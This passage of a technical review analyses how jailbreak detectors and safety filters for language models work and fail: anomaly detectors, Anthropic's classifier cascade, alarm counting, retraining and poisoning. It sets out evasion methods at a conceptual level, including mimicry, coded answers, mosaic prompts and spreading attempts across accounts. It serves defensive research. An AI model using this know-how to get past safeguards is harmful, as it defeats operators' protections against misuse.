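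The closest precedent for RTV is also discouraging. Derya and Sunar point out that other researchers had already defeated detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw hidden states. Those attackers could alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which is much more power than a chatbot's users have. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand such attackers.

### Filters against attacks aimed only at the model

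*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, from December 2025, appears more encouraging for defenders. It tests ten published jailbreak techniques on seven models, with six filters that check prompts and, in most cases, answers. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so the researchers concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

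The false alarms make this less impressive. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter flagged. The harmless prompts share their topics with the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer alarms. The last column covers CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a programming task, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Filter | Harmless prompts | Plain harmful requests | CodeChameleon prompts |
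|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5% | 77% | 1% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 39% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 0% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 97% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, so its flagging an attack doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. The useful evidence comes mostly from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, which the researchers used as a filter. It flagged at least 89% of the prompts in most combinations of attack and model. One exception was the AutoDAN attack on Mistral-7B, where o3 flagged only 23% of the prompts but 86% of the answers, and about 5% passed both checks.

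An operator also can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack. Running all six and blocking any prompt that at least one of them flags would block everything, because PromptGuard flags every prompt. Even without PromptGuard, the false alarms of the other five would add up.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a filter resists mimicry. The designers of these attacks mostly targeted the model, not a filter, and kept the prompts that worked on it. Such a collection is a sample from *M*, and a filter's detection rate is the share of the sample that lies outside *A*. If the filter catches 99% of the sample, the remaining 1% lies in the overlap of *M* and *A*, and even if it catches 100%, the rest of *M* may still contain prompts that pass. An attacker who expected a filter would also test prompts against it and keep those that both passed the filter and worked on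 the model.

The study has some evidence of this. ReNeLLM, an attack that makes its prompts read more naturally, got past several of the filters more often than cruder attacks did, though o3 usually caught it. Some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection but succeeded less often as a result. That supports the idea that it is harder to evade a filter and jailbreak the model at the same time, but these attacks date from 2025 or earlier, before their designers had much reason to work on evading filters.

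Tests with ready-made attacks are still useful when the filter fails them. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses prompts from public sources and argues that if a defence can't stop those, its supporters can't appeal to how it might do against cleverer attackers. A filter that does stop them protects against the many people who paste in a jailbreak from the internet and try nothing else.

### What repetition does

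A filter that catches 95% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can try again. If the filter catches each try with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries passes is

1 − *d*ⁿ

For *d* = 0.95 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. The table shows the same calculation for other values:

| Share of tries caught | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
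|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To hold the attacker's chance of getting a prompt past the filter in 50 tries to about 5%, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of the attacker's prompts. A prompt that passes may still fail on the model. If the filter catches 95% of the prompts and the model complies with 60% of those that pass, each try succeeds with probability 0.03, and the attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

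Tries are often not independent, though. Most filters give the same prompt the same score every time, so sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once. Similar prompts also tend to pass or fail together, as MTK's results on SAA show. Suppose that half of the attacker's wordings pass for one harmful request in ten, and none pass for the other nine. The filter still catches 95% of tries overall, but after 50 tries at each request, only about 10% of the requests have got through, instead of the 92% expected if tries were independent.

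The formula exaggerates the danger in every case of this kind. If *p* is the chance that one try at a given request passes, and *p̄* is its average over all requests, then

average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ

with equality (for more than one try) only if all requests are equally easy. The RTV test fits this picture, since the successful attempts finished fairly early and most of the others continued to the limit without result.

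The inequality assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Someone who sees which wordings the filter blocks can improve later attempts, so the true chance of success may be higher than the formula gives. Attackers can also share what they find. The seven templates in WildChat appeared nearly 10,000 times, so a prompt that succeeds once can be reused to get many more answers.

Attackers are also easier to detect when they practise on a live service. Trying 50 times to get past a filter that catches 95% of attempts would set off about 47 alarms, which the operator can use as evidence against the account. Zhang and colleagues, like Derya and Sunar, assumed that the attacker has a private copy of the model and the detector. Such an attacker can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing.

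### Detecting an attack and seeing through it

Experiments can't settle whether some undiscovered prompt would get past a detector, so researchers have also looked for mathematical limits. One limit comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program misread it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these altered pictures is as hard as classifying them correctly, apart from the computing time and a factor of two in the size of the changes. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

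Suppose a detector either labels a picture or rejects it, and never gives a wrong label to an altered version within a distance ε of the original *x*. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2. If the detector labels an altered picture *x̂*, the classifier uses that label. Otherwise, it searches for any picture within ε/2 of *x̂* that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

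Such a picture always exists, because *x* itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from *x*, so its label must be right. The search would be far too slow to use in practice, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

A claim about a detector is implausible if it implies a classifier far better than any yet built. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a detector that withstands 90% of attacks with changes of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier that withstands 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier withstood about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them failed this test. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

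The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors, since somebody might also find a much better classifier. It is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, because it requires a distance within which no change alters the correct label. RTV fits the theorem fairly closely, since it sorts prompts into harmless, openly harmful and rejected. If it withstood every change of up to 20 tokens, a slow program could use it to sort requests correctly after any change of up to 10. But changing 20 tokens can turn a short harmful question into an innocent one, and people who write jailbreaks can write new prompts instead of changing existing ones. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to be suspicious of a detector that seems to solve a problem nobody has solved for the model's own refusals.

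### Requests that a fast filter cannot read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a stronger result about prompt filters, but for a stranger situation. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The standard version asks for

*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

the remainder when one squares *r* a total of *t* times and divides by *n*, where *n* is the product of two primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. Someone who does can take a short cut.

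For example, with *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, a solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they need only the remainder of 2¹⁰ after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use a much larger *t* and an *n* far too large to factor.

In the proof, innocent-looking prompts carry an encrypted request in their choice of words, and the key is the answer to a puzzle. A specially constructed model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish these prompts from genuinely innocent ones. This holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, if secure time-lock puzzles exist.

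The result shows that no method of building fast filters can work for every possible model, but filters might still work for ordinary chatbots, which don't search the wording of their prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

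Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their theorem shows only that some models defeat such filters. An operator who doesn't trust the model has more reason to worry that it is one of these. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that if a model shares a secret key with an attacker, no filter with a practical running time can recognise their messages, even if it is slower than the model. MTK and RTV fall outside the main theorem because they read the model's own hidden states. An attacker can't exploit a limit on the detector's computation if the detector waits for the model to finish, but the detector may still fail to recognise an attack in the hidden states.

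### Meanings that no filter can check

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that prompts and answers can contain programs. A filter that must block malicious programs has to determine what a program would do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

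As Glukhov and colleagues note, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out filters that make mistakes. An operator could block all code that the filter can't verify, which would cause many false alarms, or accept that some malicious code will pass. Antivirus software has relied on such compromises for decades.

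Their second result concerns answers instead of prompts. Suppose the user knows a secret code and the model can write its answer in any code the user describes. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a harmful one. A filter that doesn't have the code, but must block every answer from which the user could recover something forbidden, has to block every answer or none.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't cover input filters. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, and an input filter can read that explanation, or at least flag a prompt that asks for encoded answers as suspicious. The proof also assumes that the model applies the code without errors. That was often unrealistic in 2023 but is much more realistic for current models that can run programs.

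The third argument from Glukhov and colleagues concerns what they call mosaic prompts, which need no secret code. An attacker can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Many of its components, such as a function that encrypts a file, also appear in legitimate software. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and assemble the results, so the method helps people with some expertise more than beginners.

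Mosaic prompts are a more basic problem for anomaly detection than cleverly disguised jailbreaks, because each prompt really is normal and the harm exists only in the combination. A detector that accepts each one has classified it correctly, so changing the threshold can't help. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend methods from computer security, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time. Monitoring can also fail if every step looks harmless. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a monitor that added up evidence over a whole conversation raised no alarm during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

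## Second checks, pooled evidence and retraining

A filter that uses a single score for each prompt produces either many false alarms or many missed attacks. Operators can ease this tradeoff by giving suspicious prompts a second, more careful check, or by gathering evidence about an account before acting against it. They also have to update the detector, because attackers change their methods.

### A cheap screen before a costlier check

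Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are supervised classifiers rather than anomaly detectors, are a well-documented example of a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which did not yet have a second stage. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules that, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers based on the rules, and programs translate and rephrase them and add known jailbreaks. Of the two classifiers trained on this material, one reads each prompt and the other reads the answer as the protected model writes it.

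Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did, so this result is weak evidence of how well a filter with few false alarms would resist attacks.

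An improved version of the classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests with jailbreaks that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, the model refused more than 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a participant in one of the company's contests found a universal jailbreak.

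*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers got around the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking material and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more compute.

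To cut the cost, Anthropic put a linear probe in front of it. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations that the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to the classifier, a modified version of a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score of an escalated exchange combines both:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

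Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025, recording what it would block without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That share includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate (FPR) can't have been higher than 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

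| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, must have come from something other than the second stage, because Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The second stage clearly did reduce the compute needed.

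Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got more than five of eight harmful questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found one, after 30 hours, and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but it rests on a single case. If the final system had been as weak per attempt as the design above it in the table, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one weakness. At the oldest design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The system is hard to break, but the test is weak evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. Contests can also miss weaknesses. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, though this took a lot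 of effort and automated tools.

### What the first stage gains

The chatbot with 10 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack, shows why a screen helps. Suppose that the first stage escalates 5.5% of all prompts and 95% of the attacks. Attacks then make up

0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.055 ≈ 0.17%

of what the second stage sees, about 17 times their share of all traffic. The second stage checks 550,000 prompts a day, including 950 attacks. If it catches 95% of those, half of its alarms will be real as long as it wrongly flags no more than about 0.16% of the harmless prompts that reach it. A filter working alone would need an FPR of about 0.009%.

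The catch is that these harmless prompts have already looked suspicious to one detector. Suppose that the second stage would wrongly flag 0.5% of all harmless prompts if it saw them all. Its precision in the cascade depends on how many of those mistakes it shares with the first stage:

| Share of escalated harmless prompts that the second stage flags | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
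| 0.5%, the same as for all harmless prompts | 2,745 | 25% |
| 2% | 10,981 | 7.6% |
| 9.1%, if it shares all its mistakes with the first stage | 49,995 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the screen saves computing time but doesn't prevent any false alarms. If both stages mistake a student's chemistry homework for an attack, the second check doesn't help that student.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe and the classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than using either alone. They chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well. Because these exchanges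 were attacks, they provide little evidence about whether the two share false alarms. The 0.05% rate on real traffic is better evidence that few false alarms got through both stages.

A cascade can also make mimicry easier. A prompt that the first stage doesn't escalate gets through, whatever the second stage would have decided. If *A*₁ is the set of prompts that the first stage lets through and *A*₂ the set that the second stage would accept, the cascade accepts

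*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂

which is at least as large as either set. A filter that blocks a prompt when either detector objects accepts only *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. The operator can make *A*₁ smaller by setting a low first threshold, which is affordable because an escalation doesn't bother the user.

An anomaly detector could serve as the first stage, but it would have to catch nearly all attacks. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK caught 55% to 74% of attacks at a target FPR of 5%. At that rate, it would escalate about as much traffic as Anthropic's probe, but a quarter to nearly half of the attacks would never reach the second stage. This comparison is rough because the 95% used above for the probe is assumed, not measured.

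### Later filters of the same design

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (June 2026) describes the same combination of probe and classifier against misuse in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody had disguised these tasks, so the result measures how well the filters recognise the subject and doesn't test their resistance to jailbreaks.

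The UK government's AI Security Institute tested that resistance. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. About two days later, they had a version that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but they could not yet complete long tasks reliably. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker also claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, which Anthropic rejects.

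At launch, Anthropic gave a limit of 5% of sessions for Fable 5's filters, which is 100 times the 0.05% of queries measured in December. Part of the gap may come from counting sessions instead of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects, and Anthropic says that refining the broad biology filter before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

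Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. Even with a two-stage design, therefore, the number of false alarms users see depends on the threshold the operator chooses.

### Counting alarms per account

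An operator can also combine the alarms from one account. Suppose that a filter has an FPR of 0.05% and that a user sends 1,000 harmless prompts. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

but the chance of three or more is only 1.4%. Now take an attacker who makes 50 tries against a filter that catches just 10% of them. The chance of three or more alarms is 89%, so even a weak filter will usually notice a persistent attacker. The table assumes that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to such an attacker:

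| Alarms needed | Innocent accounts flagged | Attackers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99.5% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 97% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 89% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.17% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.017% | 57% | 77% |
| 6 | 0.0014% | 38% | 96% |

Three alarms on one account are still poor evidence of an attacker, because innocent accounts far outnumber attackers' accounts. They are better evidence than a single alarm, since only about 1% of the same filter's alarms would be real if prompts were judged one by one. If wrongly closing an account is ten times as bad as leaving an attacker's account open, the operator needs a precision of 91%. Requiring six alarms exceeds that, but misses more than 60% of the attackers.

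These figures assume that false alarms fall on innocent users at random, which is too optimistic. Suppose that 1 innocent user in 1,000 is a biology teacher or someone else whose ordinary questions set off the filter 1% of the time. The overall FPR rises only from 0.05% to 0.051%, but about 97% of these users would trigger at least five alarms in 1,000 prompts, and precision at five alarms would fall from 77% to 33%. Requiring a sixth alarm would lower it to 29%, because that would exclude more attackers than these users. Repeated alarms may only show that a person has an unusual job, so the operator has to read the prompts before closing the account.

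Heavy users also collect more alarms, so the operator should consider how close together the alarms are. Three alarms in 50 prompts are much stronger evidence than three in 1,000. With an FPR of 0.05%, an innocent user has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of getting three or more alarms in 50 prompts.

Attackers can evade all these rules by spreading their tries over several accounts. With 50 tries from one account, the attacker in the example has an 89% chance of reaching three alarms. With five tries from each of ten accounts, the chance that any account reaches three is about 8%, and with two tries from each of 25 accounts it is zero. The operator can try to link accounts through payment details, internet addresses or similar prompts. But many innocent people may share an internet address at a university or large company, so linking accounts can also combine their false alarms.

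Counting alarms doesn't help if the prompts raise none. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 sometimes split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, some of them in fresh conversations. In four sessions they eventually obtained a working attack on the test software, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. To detect this, an operator would have to compare the content of the requests, including those the filter had passed.

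### Waiting before acting

An operator who acts on the first alarm will mostly punish innocent people, but waiting gives attackers more time. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) calculated the best time to wait after an alarm. They used dynamic programming, which accounts for the later decisions that each choice leads to. Because the optimal rule is often difficult to apply, they also derived a simpler "myopic" rule that ignores the more distant future. In simulations, it performed much like the optimal rule and better than several common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

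*The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes how to choose the detector's settings and the waiting time together. This makes sense because an operator who can wait for more evidence can tolerate more false alarms.

Waiting a day after an alarm can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose that an innocent user sends 20 prompts a day and an attacker makes ten attempts a day, with the same filter as before. After a first alarm, the innocent user has about a 1% chance of setting off another within a day, and the attacker has a 65% chance. A second alarm within the day therefore multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by about 65, while a day without one cuts those odds by about two thirds.

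But during that day, about nine of the attacker's ten tries get past the filter. Waiting therefore suits attacks that do their damage gradually and is riskier when a single answer could do serious harm. The filter can keep blocking suspicious prompts in the meantime, so the operator only has to delay the decision about the account.

Acting early isn't always best, even when the detector makes no mistakes. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that responding during an intrusion can be worse in the long run than only resetting the system from time to time, depending on how the attack develops and how well the responses work.

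### Retraining as jailbreaks change

A detector can also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks were simulated using JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreak templates. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined them with different harmful requests.

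They trained a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own verdicts. In this procedure, known as self-training, the classifier labels the new prompts, and the next version learns from those labels as if they were correct. Piet and colleagues compared this with retraining on true labels:

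| Initial data with true labels | Later training | FPR | True positive rate (TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, true labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 95.6% |
| One week | Weekly, true labels | 0.3% | 99.8% |

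Self-training works if attacks change slowly. Most of this week's jailbreaks then resemble last week's, so the classifier labels them correctly, and the updated version can recognise the slightly different ones that follow. If the classifier is first trained on only a week of data, its labels are worse, and monthly updates bring almost no benefit. Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by retraining only on the half of the prompts the classifier was least certain about. At an FPR of 1%, this gave a TPR of 97.8%, below the 98.0% of a classifier they never updated.

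The results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so the same templates appeared many times with different requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

Attacks were also far more common than on a large service, at about 17% of the prompts. Suppose the classifier labels new prompts with a TPR of 99.7% and an FPR of 0.1%. On the full dataset, it would mark about 3,890 jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts as attacks, so nearly all of those labels would be right. On a day of the chatbot's traffic, it would mark 997 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so 91% of the new "attack" examples would be harmless. The next version would then learn from these false alarms unless the operator used a second check to sort the alarms before training.

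### Testing what a prompt does to a model

Self-training did poorly on attacks that looked entirely different, so Piet and colleagues built a second detector that ignores what a prompt looks like. It first keeps only prompts whose answers a moderation program marks as harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The detector replaces the request with each of ten known harmful questions in turn and sends each version to Mistral-7B. Each question concerns a different kind of harm, and Mistral normally refuses all of them. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the detector classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

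The detector inserts different questions into a prompt and counts the kinds of harm in the model's responses. It counts kinds because a long story may keep producing the same violent scene whatever the question, while a general jailbreak makes the model answer each new one.

At an FPR of 1%, this method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, fewer than the retrained classifier caught overall. But it did much better on two automated attacks absent from the training data. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had drawn harmful answers, compared with 14% and 10% for the classifier.

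This method needs no labelled jailbreaks and can recognise new ones, which is much of what people want from anomaly detection. It tests whether a prompt weakens the model's refusals, so it does not treat every unusual prompt as dangerous. However, it can act only after the model has answered, and it needs many extra model calls for each suspicious prompt. It also misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. An attacker who needs a particular answer could write one of those, so the method is most useful for finding templates that many people share.

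### Recognising an unfamiliar source of attacks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack methods in a stream of prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, compares the hidden states of each prompt with those of several known attack methods, using the Mahalanobis distance. In effect it is an anomaly detector that treats known attacks as normal. It turns each distance into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the prompt would be for known method *k*:

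*p*ₖ = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of calibration prompts for that method. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new one, *p*ₖ is 5/100 = 0.05.

One unusual prompt is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages −log *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts for each known method. It then takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits the prompts best. It raises an alarm if this value stays at or above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row, so only the last 12 prompts affect the decision.

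The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but "false alarm" here means mistaking a known attack method for a new one. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless prompts. If the last 12 prompts are independent draws from the same known method, the probability of an alarm at that moment is at most

exp( −2 × 10.98 × (τ − μ)² / (log(*n* + 1))² )

where μ is the average of −log *p* for that method, usually about 1, and τ must be higher than μ. The number 10.98 accounts for the overlap between the three sets of ten prompts. With 99 calibration prompts, the limit is about 36% if τ is 1 above μ and 1.6% if τ is 2 above it.

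The guarantee is therefore loose, and it covers only a single moment in a stream that may last hundreds of prompts. Qian and colleagues choose τ by testing, so they can't promise a particular false alarm rate in advance either. In practice, Persist-3 did much better than the guaranteed limit, raising no alarm in any of 1,835 streams from a single known method, each 1,000 prompts long.

Persist-3 recognised 46% of the streams that switched to a new method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream recognised 65%. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Qian and colleagues also added both versions to MTK and, after an alarm, sent every later prompt in that stream to a stricter check. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Assuming the stricter check always works, Persist-3 raised this to 47.1% and the cumulative version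 to 49.7%.

These streams contained only attacks. On a live service, the operator would first have to separate the attacks from the other traffic, and most of the alarms would probably be false. A run of students' equations would match no known attack method either, so Persist-3 might report it as a new one. Alarms from several unrelated attackers would also be mixed, and Persist-3 works less well when the source changes every few prompts.

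### When retraining learns attacks as normal

Retraining can also make a detector worse. If the classifier of Piet and colleagues misses a new jailbreak, the prompt enters the next training set labelled as harmless, and the next version is more likely to miss it too. They found that these errors stayed limited in their data because the jailbreaks changed slowly. An attacker who knows about the retraining could cause such mislabelling deliberately. This is called poisoning, and Wagner and Soto excluded it from their experiment.

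An anomaly detector is especially exposed to attackers if it relearns what is normal from live traffic. The degree of exposure depends on how the operator selects the data. Suppose the operator of MTK replaced its 800 harmless reference prompts with a random sample of the chatbot's 10 million daily prompts. MTK scores a prompt by its ten nearest harmless neighbours, so an attacker might want to plant ten prompts in the sample. The attacker would have to send 125,000 prompts a day to get ten into the sample on average. If the operator instead kept every accepted prompt as a reference, sending ten might be enough.

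Learning only from accepted prompts creates another problem. Suppose that each week the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the prompts that the filter accepted the week before. The filter flags 5% of harmless prompts in the first week. In the second it also flags 5% of the remaining 95%, and so on. By the tenth week it flags

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of harmless prompts, even if users haven't changed at all. To avoid this, the operator has to put harmless prompts that the filter wrongly flagged back into the data, which means that somebody has to identify them.

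Data from outside the service is harder to poison. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless examples from contractors instead of real users, and took the labels of their synthetic examples from the rules. But such data may differ from real traffic, as Dolly did when Tehabsim and colleagues used it to set thresholds. One compromise is to train on outside data and use real traffic only to set the threshold, after people have checked a sample of it.

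Swanda and colleagues describe several safeguards of this kind in Cisco's system. Analysts write signatures for a new attack straight away, which gives customers some protection during the slower retraining. A retrained model may block prompts that the old one allowed, so Cisco first runs both on real traffic without letting the new one block anything. Cisco can also return to the old version if something goes wrong. People still label some prompts themselves so that they notice when the automatic labels begin to drift from human judgement.
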